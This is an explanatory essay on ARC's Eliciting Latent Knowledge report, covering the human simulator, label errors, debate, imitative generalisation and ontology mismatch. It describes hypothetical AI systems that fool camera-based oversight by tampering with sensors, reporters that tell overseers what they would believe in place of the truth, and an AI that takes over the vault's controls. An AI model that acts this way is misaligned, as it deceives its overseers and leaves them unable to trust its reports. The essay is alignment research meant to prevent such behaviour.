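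Demski preferred to start with the people who want help. A patient might trust an eminent psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves. Similarly, people could come to believe that an AI's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own, even if they can't understand its model. Demski proposed that an AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track the things they care about. The estimates have to match the truth as people conceive of it, because an AI that only had to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them. People would still have to know which models to trust, and that is hard to judge in exactly the cases where the AI knows more than they do.

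A commenter doubted that losing a concept does much harm, since somebody who stops believing in ghosts will still want to protect their family. This seems right for most beliefs in ghosts, but Demski's post considers a society that justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to please ancestral ghosts. If its members stopped believing in the ghosts, they might keep all these values, some of them or none, and they would not trust their first reaction. Another commenter objected to treating human values as a precise target, because people are inconsistent and have views about how to resolve their inconsistencies.

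Some of Wentworth's readers made a more basic objection, that a capable AI will understand what people mean by their words. Language models have made this more persuasive, since they use most everyday words much as people do. But an AI can have the right concept even if training hasn't attached its goal to that concept. A reply under Demski's post points out that feedback on outputs alone can't show whether training has done so. Christiano's loss had this problem, since it failed to separate the honest M* from BAD. User2's button has it too, however well the AI understands the word "strawberry".

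### Carrying goals and carrying facts

This older work is about how to carry goals from one model to another. An Arbital tutorial on *ontology identification* defines the problem as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways. ELK covers only the transfer of plain facts. The reporter has to say whether the diamond is in the room, and people can decide for themselves how much they care. It doesn't have to determine how to value carbon-14 or what a believer in ghosts ought to want. Christiano and colleagues chose questions that they considered straightforward and not "philosophically fraught".

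Facts and values are not always easy to separate, since even whether there is a person in the room could depend on who counts as a person. A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If translating facts correctly requires understanding human values, and the training data contains only answers to objective questions, it is unclear where that understanding would come from. ARC could avoid much of this trouble by leaving out borderline cases, but Yudkowsky's problem would remain because people also supply the reporter's labels.

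## Why does a reporter that imitates people score as well as an honest one?

People can grade a reporter only on its answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that work differently but give the same answers wherever people understand what happened. The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

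### Two ways to answer a question

The direct translator starts from the variables in the predictor's model. Suppose a person represents the diamond's location with a single variable, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The translator searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the person's descriptions fits those coordinates, and sets the person's variable accordingly. It computes each of the person's other variables with a suitable function of the predictor's variables, then answers the question using the variables the person would have used.

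Nobody knows how to write these functions in general. ARC said it could not specify precisely what they should do, or even why they should exist. It reasoned informally that both models predict well because each somehow corresponds to the real world, so a translation could go from the predictor's model to the world and then to the person's model. ARC did not have to settle this, because its counterexamples could use cases where the right translation is obvious, such as the grid of positions.

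The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It extracts only the earlier footage, the action sequence and the forecast of the later footage. It then runs human inference on these, working out what values a person who saw them would infer for their own variables, and uses those values to answer the question.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, which Christiano wrote earlier in 2021, expresses both procedures as formulas. Let s be a possible history of the world in human terms, and s′ a history in the AI's terms. O(s) is what the sensors would show in history s, P(s) is the probability a person gives it, and O′ and P′ are the AI's equivalents. Given a question q and observations ω, the two answers are:

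HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Answer reads the reply off a set of beliefs expressed in human terms, and c translates the AI's histories into human ones. HumanAnswer infers what happened using the person's model, while IntendedAnswer infers it using the AI's model and then translates the result with c. Suppose that in one history there is a cat in the room, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The function c translates these into two different human histories, but a person inferring from the video would conclude in both cases that the cat is real.

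An honest translation can still leave things out, because c discards whatever the human model doesn't include. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, the person learns that Alice is sick but not why. Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem. He later thought, tentatively, that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people do understand, and an honest reporter could describe those consequences.

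ARC also wrote both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor keeps track of individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and explain the changing counts in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has a size of five and moves diagonally. To find the probability that a D is at a given place and time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a D and adds up the predictor's probabilities for every history in which that pattern appears there and then. The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out what a person would infer from them, and averages the results. If another arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the simulator would report a D and the translator would not.

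### A theft behind a screen

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will steal the diamond. They expect the video to show a diamond 99 per cent of the time if the real one is still there and 1 per cent of the time if it is gone. A thief has taken the diamond and put a screen displaying a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video shows a diamond.

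By Bayes' rule, the person's new probability of theft is (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99), or 0.0005 / 0.941, which is about 0.05 per cent. The predictor's model includes the screen and gives a 97 per cent probability of theft. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers that it is almost certainly gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, with a probability of about 99.95 per cent.

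The simulator has correctly calculated what follows from a model in which the camera is nearly always right. A person who knew about the screen would realise that the picture looks the same either way, so it would give them no reason to lower their estimate below 5 per cent.

The two reporters agree when the theft is visible. If the video shows an empty pedestal, the person's probability of theft rises to (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84 per cent. The person concludes that the diamond is gone, so the simulator gives that answer. The translator gives the same answer because the diamond also leaves the room in the predictor's model.

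ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical video, only one of which still contains the diamond. The simulator says that the diamond is on the pedestal in both worlds, because it bases its answer only on the video and the actions. The translator says so only for the world that still contains the diamond. If training produces the simulator, adding a reporter does not help the owner of the SmartVault. The reporter would tell raters that the diamond is safe whenever the video and the actions look innocent, so a plan that fools people would still get a high score.

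### Ten clips out of ten thousand

Suppose the trainers collect 10,000 clips, and people label each one by whether the diamond is still in the room. In ARC's more detailed version of the set-up, the predictor receives the camera's recording and infers the best explanation for it, and the reporter uses that explanation to answer. People then give each answer a loss, which is zero if the answer is good. If they understand every clip and label it correctly, the honest reporter and the one that imitates people both answer correctly every time, so each has a total loss of zero.

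Now suppose that 10 of the clips fool the people who label them, so they label the diamond as present when it is gone. The translator answers truthfully and disagrees with all 10 labels, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and agrees with every label. The trainers could instead discard these clips, or find out what happened and correct the labels. The results would be as follows.

| Clips and labels | Translator's answers marked wrong | Simulator's answers marked wrong |
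|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clips, none of which fools people | 0 | 0 |
| 10 clips fool people, wrong labels kept | 10 | 0 |
| 10 clips fool people, clips thrown out | 0 | 0 |
| 10 clips fool people, labels corrected | 0 | 10 |

When the labels are what people believe, the simulator never does worse than the translator, and it does better whenever those beliefs are wrong. Careful labelling can at most make the two score equally. The simulator does worse only when someone who knows more than the people who watched the clip corrects the labels. Even then, a reporter could learn to imitate whoever made the corrections, and this problem affects every attempt to build a richer dataset.

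This comparison assumes that the simulator copies human inference exactly. A crude copy would make mistakes even on clips that people label correctly, so a model that predicts human judgments poorly might score better by translating. The simulator also has no advantage when labellers make mistakes it can't predict. If a labeller presses the wrong key at random, both reporters will usually disagree with the label.

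In ARC's worst case, the simulator has neither weakness. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's contest for new training strategies, gives a general rule for finding worst cases. If a proposal trains a model with a particular loss function, the breaker should consider a model that chooses its outputs to minimise exactly that loss. When the loss measures agreement with human labels, such a model predicts the labels.

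*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point with a list of questions and answers that contains a single wrong label. Saying what the questioner thinks is true still fits the whole list, but telling the truth no longer does. In the essay's hypothetical example, someone asks the resulting model for a superintelligent insight and is delighted to hear that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems.

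### Why ARC set label errors aside

Some earlier writers had treated mistaken labels as the main obstacle. Yudkowsky's argument about User2, who labels plastic strawberries as real, depends on the claim that the best predictor of her labels includes a model of her. Christiano and colleagues agreed that training would favour the simulator if people made systematic mistakes, but put the issue in an appendix.

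They argued that removing the mistakes in the labels would not be enough, because the two reporters would then score equally well and nobody knows which one gradient descent would find. They also thought a method that reliably found the translator with perfect labels would probably tolerate some errors. It made sense to look for such a method first, because without one, nobody could tell how accurate the labels needed to be.

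The clips behind the screen show how this margin of error could work. Suppose the reporters give probabilities, and training picks the reporter with the lowest total penalty, measured in bits. The penalty is the length of the reporter's description plus a measure of how badly it predicts the labels. On a clip that fools people, the translator gives the label only a 3 per cent chance of being right, which adds −log₂(0.03), or about 5 bits, to its penalty. The simulator's penalty barely rises. Ten such clips put the translator about 50 bits behind. If its description were 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, it would still be well ahead overall, but it would lose that lead after about 200 mistakes. At one mistake per 1,000 clips, that takes 200,000 clips. A fixed preference for the translator therefore can't keep it ahead if people keep adding data and making mistakes at the same rate.

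ARC suggested several ways to keep the number of mistakes low. One is to stop asking the reporter to match human answers exactly. The trainers generate an alternative to each answer, and the reporter gets a loss of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. This also addresses a problem that a commenter raised about Christiano's earlier work. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a model has to understand how people think to predict which wording they would choose. Under ARC's rule, an honest answer isn't penalized for unusual wording. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, an answer that gave this a 10 per cent chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. ARC thought trainers could solve this by drawing many specific outcomes from the predictor and asking about each.

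The trainers could also train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken. People would then decline to judge many clips, which does no harm as long as enough clear ones remain. ARC expected a critic to spot such mistakes fairly easily if it could predict both the truth and what people would conclude. However, a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so the trainers would need some way to keep the critic honest.

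The trainers could also train the reporter on less data. If it needs only 10,000 examples, they can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But the usual ways to make learning faster might favour the simulator, and in the hardest cases the honest reporter is complicated and may need a lot of data. Finally, the trainers could look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers where the honest reporter and the simulator would disagree, then recheck or discard those labels.

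ARC wanted only about one labelling error in a dataset of a billion examples, and thought this might be achievable with enough care. It offered no measurements to support this, and the effort required is one reason it suggested rechecking only the most influential examples. But ARC's decision to set errors aside doesn't depend on whether people can label so accurately, because perfect labels are the most favourable assumption for the honest reporter. If a strategy might still produce the simulator under that assumption, it fails ARC's test.

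Christiano had already described a less demanding standard in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He argued that labels don't have to be perfect, so long as they aren't wrong in any way the model can identify. If somebody counting the chairs in a room misses a hidden one, and the model doesn't know about it either, the mistake doesn't favor imitation over honesty. Mistakes are harmful when the model knows the right answer and understands why people got it wrong. The model might then be able to explain the mistake, and people would only have to find the explanation plausible enough to withdraw the label.

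### Christiano's earlier attempt

The post about chairs is one of several Christiano wrote on the problem in 2021, before he had the SmartVault example. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an earlier version of the plan to train only on easy questions. The AI learns both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions, and people hope it will tell them everything it knows. For example, if it buys a stock because it expects the company to announce a merger, it should mention the merger when asked.

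Christiano had discussed alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years, and he had the impression that many of the optimists expected this sort of plan to work once models were smart enough. But many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the project. He thought he differed from the sceptics mainly in method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

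These posts contrast the instrumental policy, which Christiano had called BAD in 2020, with an intended policy that answers honestly. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* focuses on a version of the instrumental policy that predicts the answer the labelling process would produce. Suppose an AI watches several days of video and has to answer questions about what Alice will do next. If it predicts that somebody will blackmail her, an AI following the intended policy says so when asked, while one following the instrumental policy says so only if the labellers would find out.

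A commenter doubted that imitating people really differs from reporting honestly, since people set up the training and any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but replied that everyone accepts people can be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them must be something different. He gave the example of a model that says nobody entered a data centre when it knows that an intruder got in and altered the surveillance logs. The commenter answered that "nobody" might reasonably mean "nobody unauthorised". The word is ambiguous in that way, but the model's answer is still wrong, because the intruder was unauthorised. Another commenter argued that the answers to some questions, such as whether a painting is good art, can't be predicted without knowing about the person who gives them, so even the right model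 has to include a model of that person.

Apart from label errors, Christiano worried mainly, as he had about BAD, that a model already able to predict people would need little extra to imitate them but would need new machinery for translation to answer honestly. He added that the meanings of words contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

He illustrated this with invented sizes. The world model takes a trillion bits to describe. The honest output takes another 10,000 bits and the imitative one only 1,000, so a preference for short descriptions selects imitation.

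To fix this, he proposed training a model with both outputs in two stages. The first stage fixes both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions, and takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest, but accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of reliably labelled questions. Most possible models of people would use words wrongly and fail this test. If only one in 2^10,000 passes, the second stage needs 10,000 fewer bits, or N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for imitation alone, because the bits used to describe language also narrow down how people talk.

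This could at best produce a tie, because a model can always make its two outputs agree by copying one from the other. To break the tie, Christiano proposed labelling some questions in two ways. The simple way is to ask a person, and the complex way uses camera footage, many people's answers and help from AI systems to correct some of the mistakes the simple way makes. A model that imitates the simple labels would then no longer fit the data, and he hoped that one that imitates the complex labels, which would still fit, would take more bits to describe than an honest one. He called his assumptions "somewhat-heroic", and in *A naive alignment strategy* he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by a researcher who worked with him on the idea, describes numerous problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

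### Whether the reporter borrows its model of people

If the danger comes from a model of people that the AI already has, an obvious response is to keep the reporter from using that model. According to an Alignment Newsletter summary posted under *A naive alignment strategy*, Christiano considered stopping the AI from learning about people at all. He concluded that this would deal with the problems he had described so far but would be hard to do in practice.

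Christiano's post on world-model mismatches gave a reason to think it might not be enough anyway. HumanAnswer needs a description of how a person models the world, while IntendedAnswer needs the translation c. If the AI's concepts are very different from human ones, c could be more complicated than the whole human model. Imitation would then be simpler even for a reporter that had to build its model of people from scratch. He was not very confident in this argument and thought c might turn out to be simple. He also found that his two-stage proposal didn't seem to work in this case.

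The ARC report adopted the newer version, a change that Christiano and colleagues described as a small step forward. They still thought that real reporters would probably reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, and that this was almost inevitable if the two were trained together. Such reuse is called weight sharing, because both parts of the system use the same parameters. But they did not want their counterexamples to depend on it. A method that only prevents reuse leaves the reporter free to model people independently, so they considered independent modelling the harder problem. It is also a simpler and more general example, since it applies even to predictors in domains that contain no people.

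They also considered whether weight sharing might help the honest reporter, since a predictor that models people already contains information about how people use words. They doubted it because they expected that the human simulator could use the same information equally well.

The older assumption seems more realistic for a language model, which learns by predicting what people write. Such a model already has much of what a human simulator needs, so imitation should take less work than it does for the reporter in ARC's example. If a training strategy can't rule out imitation when the reporter has to model people from scratch, it is unlikely to rule it out when much of that work is already done.

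## Can better training data tell the two apart?

The human simulator does worse than the direct translator only when the labels come from somebody better informed than the viewer. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways to produce clips that would fool a viewer but whose true outcome the trainers knew in some other way. They considered three schemes and found a counterexample to each, even assuming that people could overcome all the practical difficulties.

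### A person operates the vault

The simplest way to get such clips is to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault's actuators by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. The operator may be no cleverer than the viewers, but knows what the plan was meant to do because they chose it.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator watches the first part of the video, comes up with vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer sees the video and the list of actions, considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anybody used them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the clip as tampering, so a reporter that imitates the viewer gets it wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected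 the tampering. Occasionally the operator may fool the predictor too, and the direct translator is then marked wrong even though it accurately reported what the predictor had inferred.

The viewer could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it, and failed only because there were too many possibilities to consider. Working out a plan can be far harder than following an explanation of it. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, an equally clever viewer might need an astronomically long time to recover it.

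But a reporter can also close much of the gap by searching harder. Suppose each viewer thinks of three vulnerabilities at random, and the operator is equally likely to use any of the hundred. A reporter that imitates one viewer catches the tampering in 3 per cent of these clips. One that checks fifty vulnerabilities catches it in half of them, and one that checks all hundred catches it every time. Each extra check reduces the loss, so training may produce a reporter that still uses only human concepts but searches more thoroughly than any person. ARC describes such a reporter as doing the best inference it can in the human Bayes net.

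*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as a reporter that works out answers for itself, much as people do, and warns against imagining it as one that wants to look good to people. This description fits the more thorough reporter well, since that reporter can check a hundred vulnerabilities without considering which answer anybody would like to hear.

This reporter can score as well as the translator without finding every hidden cause. If the operator hacks the camera and the predictor still forecasts the video correctly, the predictor must have identified the vulnerability. A reporter that searches human explanations equally well will identify it too. It fails only where the predictor also fails, and the translator gives a wrong answer there too. So if the reporter has enough compute for the search, no clip in the training data favours the translator.

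The two reporters disagree once the vault's AI uses knowledge that no person has. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't understand, under conditions that look harmless to them. The translator reports the tampering because the predictor's model includes it, while the other reporter applies everything people know and finds nothing wrong.

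A reporter trained on the operator's labels might be expected to account for why anybody would choose such a strange sequence of actions. But a human operator could only have hit on it by accident, and would be as surprised by the result as a viewer, so a reporter that predicts the operator's answer would still miss the tampering. ARC conceded that such an accident is too improbable to be the best explanation. But the training data contains nothing so improbable, so a reporter might easily generalise this way. The best explanation could also be something worse, such as a more intelligent AI having killed the operator and taken over the controls.

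The trainers also cannot count on discovering the tampering later and correcting the label. In its contest, ARC asked for methods that work even if no later action reveals anything wrong. For example, the AI may have disconnected the camera and actuators from the real room and connected them to a simulation that convinces people.

### AI systems help people understand more

If people miss an attack because they don't know enough physics, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. People alone might not keep up with a fast-learning AI, so AI assistants would help propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results. An operator who has learned the fact about transistors can use it to tamper with the camera, then label the resulting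 clip correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts will get that clip wrong.

The assistants would have to be trustworthy. Researchers have proposed training them through debate in front of a human judge, iterated amplification with many copies of a model, or recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help judge the next one's work. All these methods try to break a task, or the job of evaluating it, into pieces small enough for a person to check.

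ARC assumed that such methods work, so that the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. It did so because Christiano thought that the most severe obstacles to debate and amplification remain even if the methods work as intended. The assumption was still generous. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used problems in code, logic and mathematics to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge, and found that debate did better specifically when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of capability.

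The obstacle in the ARC report is that people may need more effort than gradient descent to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent can improve the predictor through changes that nobody understands, whereas science improves people's picture of the world through changes they do understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to take equal effort, and either might take less for a given piece of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less effort than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In future, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, even if people knew nothing about those networks except that they made good predictions.

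Suppose, as an invented example, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the owner has another 10 for the reporter and the assistants. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would take 500 units, the computation will run out when people understand only part of it. Training may then produce a reporter that does the best inference it can with everything people have learned so far. As far as they and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. But it will miss tampering that exploits something they haven't learned.

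### Whether a solution has to be cheap

This counterexample depends on ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive, meaning that it uses only slightly more computation than training the same AI without the safety measure. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation needed for the AI itself. Without the competitiveness requirement, ARC expected that people could eventually understand the missing facts, given enough time or help.

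*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) questions whether the requirement makes sense for the SmartVault, since the owner of a diamond isn't competing with anybody. The post's author had expected ARC to find a fatal flaw in debate and amplification, but ARC's only objection was that they might need a lot of computation. In a comic dialogue, a man who told his friends they were wasting their money on a debate-based vault that costs five times as much as his comes home from holiday to find his diamond gone and the vault's mechanical arm holding a photograph in front of the camera. The post also argues that a well-designed system would give the reporter enough computation to keep up with the vault's AI. Alternatively, AI systems could debate the vault's plans and a person could choose between them.

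This is a fair criticism of the example, since a vault's low price doesn't make up for losing the diamond. But the post accepts that cost could be crucial if AI companies are racing one another, which is closer to the situation that worried ARC. Christiano and colleagues wanted to remove the economic incentive to take risks with AI, and a safe method that costs five times as much would leave that incentive in place.

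The criticism does narrow what the counterexample shows. The counterexample gives no reason to think that debate or amplification would mislead somebody with the resources to do enough of it. But there are other reasons for doubt. The training data would still be finite, and nobody has shown that people with good assistants and unlimited time would discover everything a predictor might learn.

The claim that science is less efficient than gradient descent is a guess. ARC called it plausible and acknowledged that a builder might be able to refute it by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. It wasn't clear to ARC how that argument would go, or how a builder could catch the breaker in a contradiction if the breaker simply said "no" whenever the builder asked whether people could learn some fact by a particular method. Saying "no" isn't evidence,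 but under ARC's rules the builder has to show that the breaker's scenario is impossible. The scenario only requires that gradient descent easily finds one fact that people don't have the resources to discover, and that the fact is useful for fooling a camera.

### Searching for a model that people can use

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could use a similar search to improve their own picture of the world. ARC considered doing this with imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the proposal with an example about dog breeds.

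Suppose people have a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky is standing on snow. They want to label another set, D′, in which some huskies are standing on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it might learn that any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit D equally well. Imitative generalisation tries to use human judgement to choose between them, because even a person who didn't know what a husky looks like would find the rule about white pixels absurd.

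It searches for a set of instructions, z, that maximises this score:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), with the sum taken over every photograph x and label y in D.

P(z) is the prior, or how plausible a person finds the instructions before looking at the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person would assign to label y for photograph x if they accepted the instructions. The search tries too many instructions for people to judge them all, so two models learn to imitate these judgements, and the trainers keep updating the models as the search continues. People find it hard to state such probabilities directly, so they compare pairs of options.

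Suppose both husky rules predict the labels in D equally well, and a person gives the fluffy-dog rule a prior of one in ten and the white-pixel rule a prior of one in a million (both numbers are invented). Using base-2 logarithms, the fluffy-dog rule scores about 17 bits higher, so it is chosen.

By Bayes' rule, the best instructions approximate what a person would believe if they could study all of D. People use these instructions to label some of the photographs in D′, and another model learns to imitate their labels. People decide how a rule learned from dogs on snow applies to dogs on grass, so each model only has to imitate people on the same kind of examples it trained on.

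Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to the vault. Here z is a change to the human Bayes net, scored by how well a person who adopted it, with help from AI assistants, would predict the video. The search uses about as much computation as training an ordinary predictor. A person then operates the vault with the improved net and labels the results. This should produce clips that defeat a reporter limited to what people could learn through science, because the operator now knows things that people couldn't have learned that way within the budget.

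Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One difficulty is choosing a form for z. Text is hard to search over because there is no gradient to follow, and it would take an extremely long text to explain everything a vision model has learned about images. Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use parts of the network without understanding them in detail. For example, a blind person could label a photograph by checking which features the network had detected.

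The notes would have to be accurate. A note that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits D just as well as a correct one. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds without any sign of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat, and give that combination of network and notes a low prior. It is unclear whether notes could ever explain a network well enough for people to do this reliably. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later walk-through, says it would be an understatement that some details still needed working out. ARC assumed, as it had with debate, that researchers could solve the technical problems.

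### A model with no diamond in it

ARC hoped the search would add to the human net without changing its familiar parts. For example, people might gain a better model of transistors while "diamond" and "robber" kept their usual meanings. But the search rewards accurate predictions of the video, and the net that predicts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. Or it may keep the old names but change what they refer to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. A person who adopts such a net can predict what the camera will show, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label whether the diamond is in the room.

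The prior favours familiar concepts, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose an unfamiliar net predicts each frame of video 0.001 bits better than the best familiar one. Over a billion frames, its advantage grows to a million bits. To keep the familiar net ahead, the prior would have to treat it as more than 2^1,000,000 times as likely. A prior that strong would also exclude many of the discoveries the search is supposed to make.

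In the earlier schemes, people lacked some knowledge about the vault but could still say what their labels meant. Here, the model that should help them label the clips no longer contains the concept they want to label. This is the ARC report's first case of an ontology mismatch, where the better model's variables do not correspond in any simple way to human concepts.

People might avoid the mismatch by using gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and keeping their ordinary concepts for everything else. Christiano and colleagues noted that this raises subtle questions about how the narrow models would fit together and how narrow they would have to be. They set the idea aside, as they had set aside adding more sensors, because they wanted a solution for the worst case, in which AI systems quickly develop broad, useful pictures of the world that nobody understands.

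They still thought the problem might be solvable, because people may be able to understand a model that no person could have discovered. As an analogy, they imagined that aliens simulating our universe gave us the program, a computer that could run it and software that turned the result into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules through science. If they could watch it run, they might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to the people and objects in the video. The right correspondence might even be obvious once somebody found it, and the trainers could then use it to define a loss for the reporter.

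But ARC wanted to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any network, and could not yet do so. Barnes had raised a more basic doubt about whether the knowledge in every network can take a form that people understand. Without a way to recognise the right correspondence, the trainers again have a model that predicts well and a set of labelled examples, and searching for a reporter that fits those examples might still produce an imitator.

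Christiano and colleagues still call this imitator the human simulator, although the person it simulates has changed from an ordinary viewer to someone who considers every human idea, and then to someone who has learned as much science as the budget allows. Each improvement in the labels only gave the reporter a better-informed person to imitate, and the last scheme could leave people with no way to label the diamond. When ARC announced its contest, it suspected that better data alone would never be enough. It thought the training loss would probably have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

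## Why was the failure called an ontology mismatch and not a training bug?

If better labels only give the reporter a better-informed person to imitate, the labels may not be the source of the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the hard part is working out how the predictor's concepts relate to human ones. They call this problem ontology identification and treat it as a special case of ELK, which covers every model that gradient descent might produce. The special case is limited to models that make inferences in a probabilistic model of the world. That world model corresponds in some way to the one people use, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. "Inference" is meant broadly and includes deducing conclusions from premises stated in formal logic.

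The term comes from older work on carrying goals from one model to another. Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but they wanted a name that would mean more to people in machine learning. They chose a new one after talking to other alignment researchers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where people were interested in the problem long before ARC was. Christiano and colleagues were also less confident than earlier writers that the inside of a predictor would look like what people usually call a world model.

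### How concepts can fail to line up

The standard example is a deep change in physics. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and simple fluids, while an AI thinks only in terms of atoms and empty space. Or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI describes everything as vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful for building simple examples but did not think them very likely. They also expected these cases to be comparatively easy, because ordinary science is well suited to working out how small parts make up familiar things. A suitable regulariser, a penalty that makes training prefer one of several equally accurate models, would also make it relatively easy to pick out the right translation.

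An AI might use higher-level concepts that people lack. For example, it might make long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. Those principles would still have consequences for individuals, and the AI should be good at predicting what individuals say. But if its concepts are very different from human ones, training might produce the human simulator instead of a reporter that works out those consequences.

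ARC was by far the most worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. ARC could only suggest what such a model would be like. It might mix beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. ARC pointed to large language models, in which people could recognise some of the internal computations but not many others. These models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had identified yet, or some of their computations might have no short explanation and become harder to understand as the models became more capable than people.

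"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats both possibilities as plausible, but suggests that the optimistic one may partly reflect a lack of imagination. Researchers have since gathered evidence about which concepts networks use, but in 2021 the fear that these concepts would be unlike ours rested largely on how little anybody knew about them. If that fear is right, the reporter's task is much harder than translating from atoms, because there may be no short translation and people may not recognise a correct one.

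### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues wrote both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, which, unlike the loosely specified SmartVault, has exact rules. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. A square of four live cells on its own never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside the square has more than two.

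The predictor has learned these rules. It keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. When it receives an observation, it discards every history that conflicts with the observation and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the counts with a short list of objects. The list includes the five-cell D, which moves diagonally; an A, which has size four and stays still; and a B, which has size three and moves back and forth. They label anything confusing "Active" if it grows and shrinks randomly and "Stable" if it doesn't. Objects that collide become Active, and an Active region emits a D on 2 per cent of steps. These rules are rough, but people can use them to answer questions such as where a particular D will be in four steps.

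Each familiar object is in fact a precise pattern of cells, so it is clear what an honest reporter should do. Let c be a history of cells and P_AI(c) the probability that the predictor gives it. When somebody asks how likely it is that an object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters calculate:

Translator = Σ P_AI(c) × match(c)

Simulator = Σ P_AI(c) × P_H(object | counts in c)

Both sums run over every history c. The function match(c) is 1 if the object's cell pattern appears in c at that place and time, and 0 otherwise. P_H is the probability a person would assign to the object being there after seeing the counts that c produces.

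In an invented case, the count in one block falls by five while the count in the next block rises by five. People are 95 per cent sure that a D crossed the boundary. The predictor gives a probability of 0.1 to a history in which they are right, and 0.9 to one in which five cells died in the first block and an unrelated collision added five to the second. The translator answers (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0), or 10 per cent. The simulator answers (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.95), or 95 per cent, because both histories produce the same counts.

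### How the imitator can become the shorter program

Most parts of the two programs are simple, and Christiano and colleagues assume that these parts add little to the length of either program. The translator also needs a list of the cell patterns that correspond to human objects. The simulator instead needs the rules people expect objects to follow.

The list grows in proportion to the number of cells in each object. The rules grow more slowly, because a spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) can move in a straight line at a fixed speed however many cells it has. With large enough objects, the list may therefore be longer than the rules.

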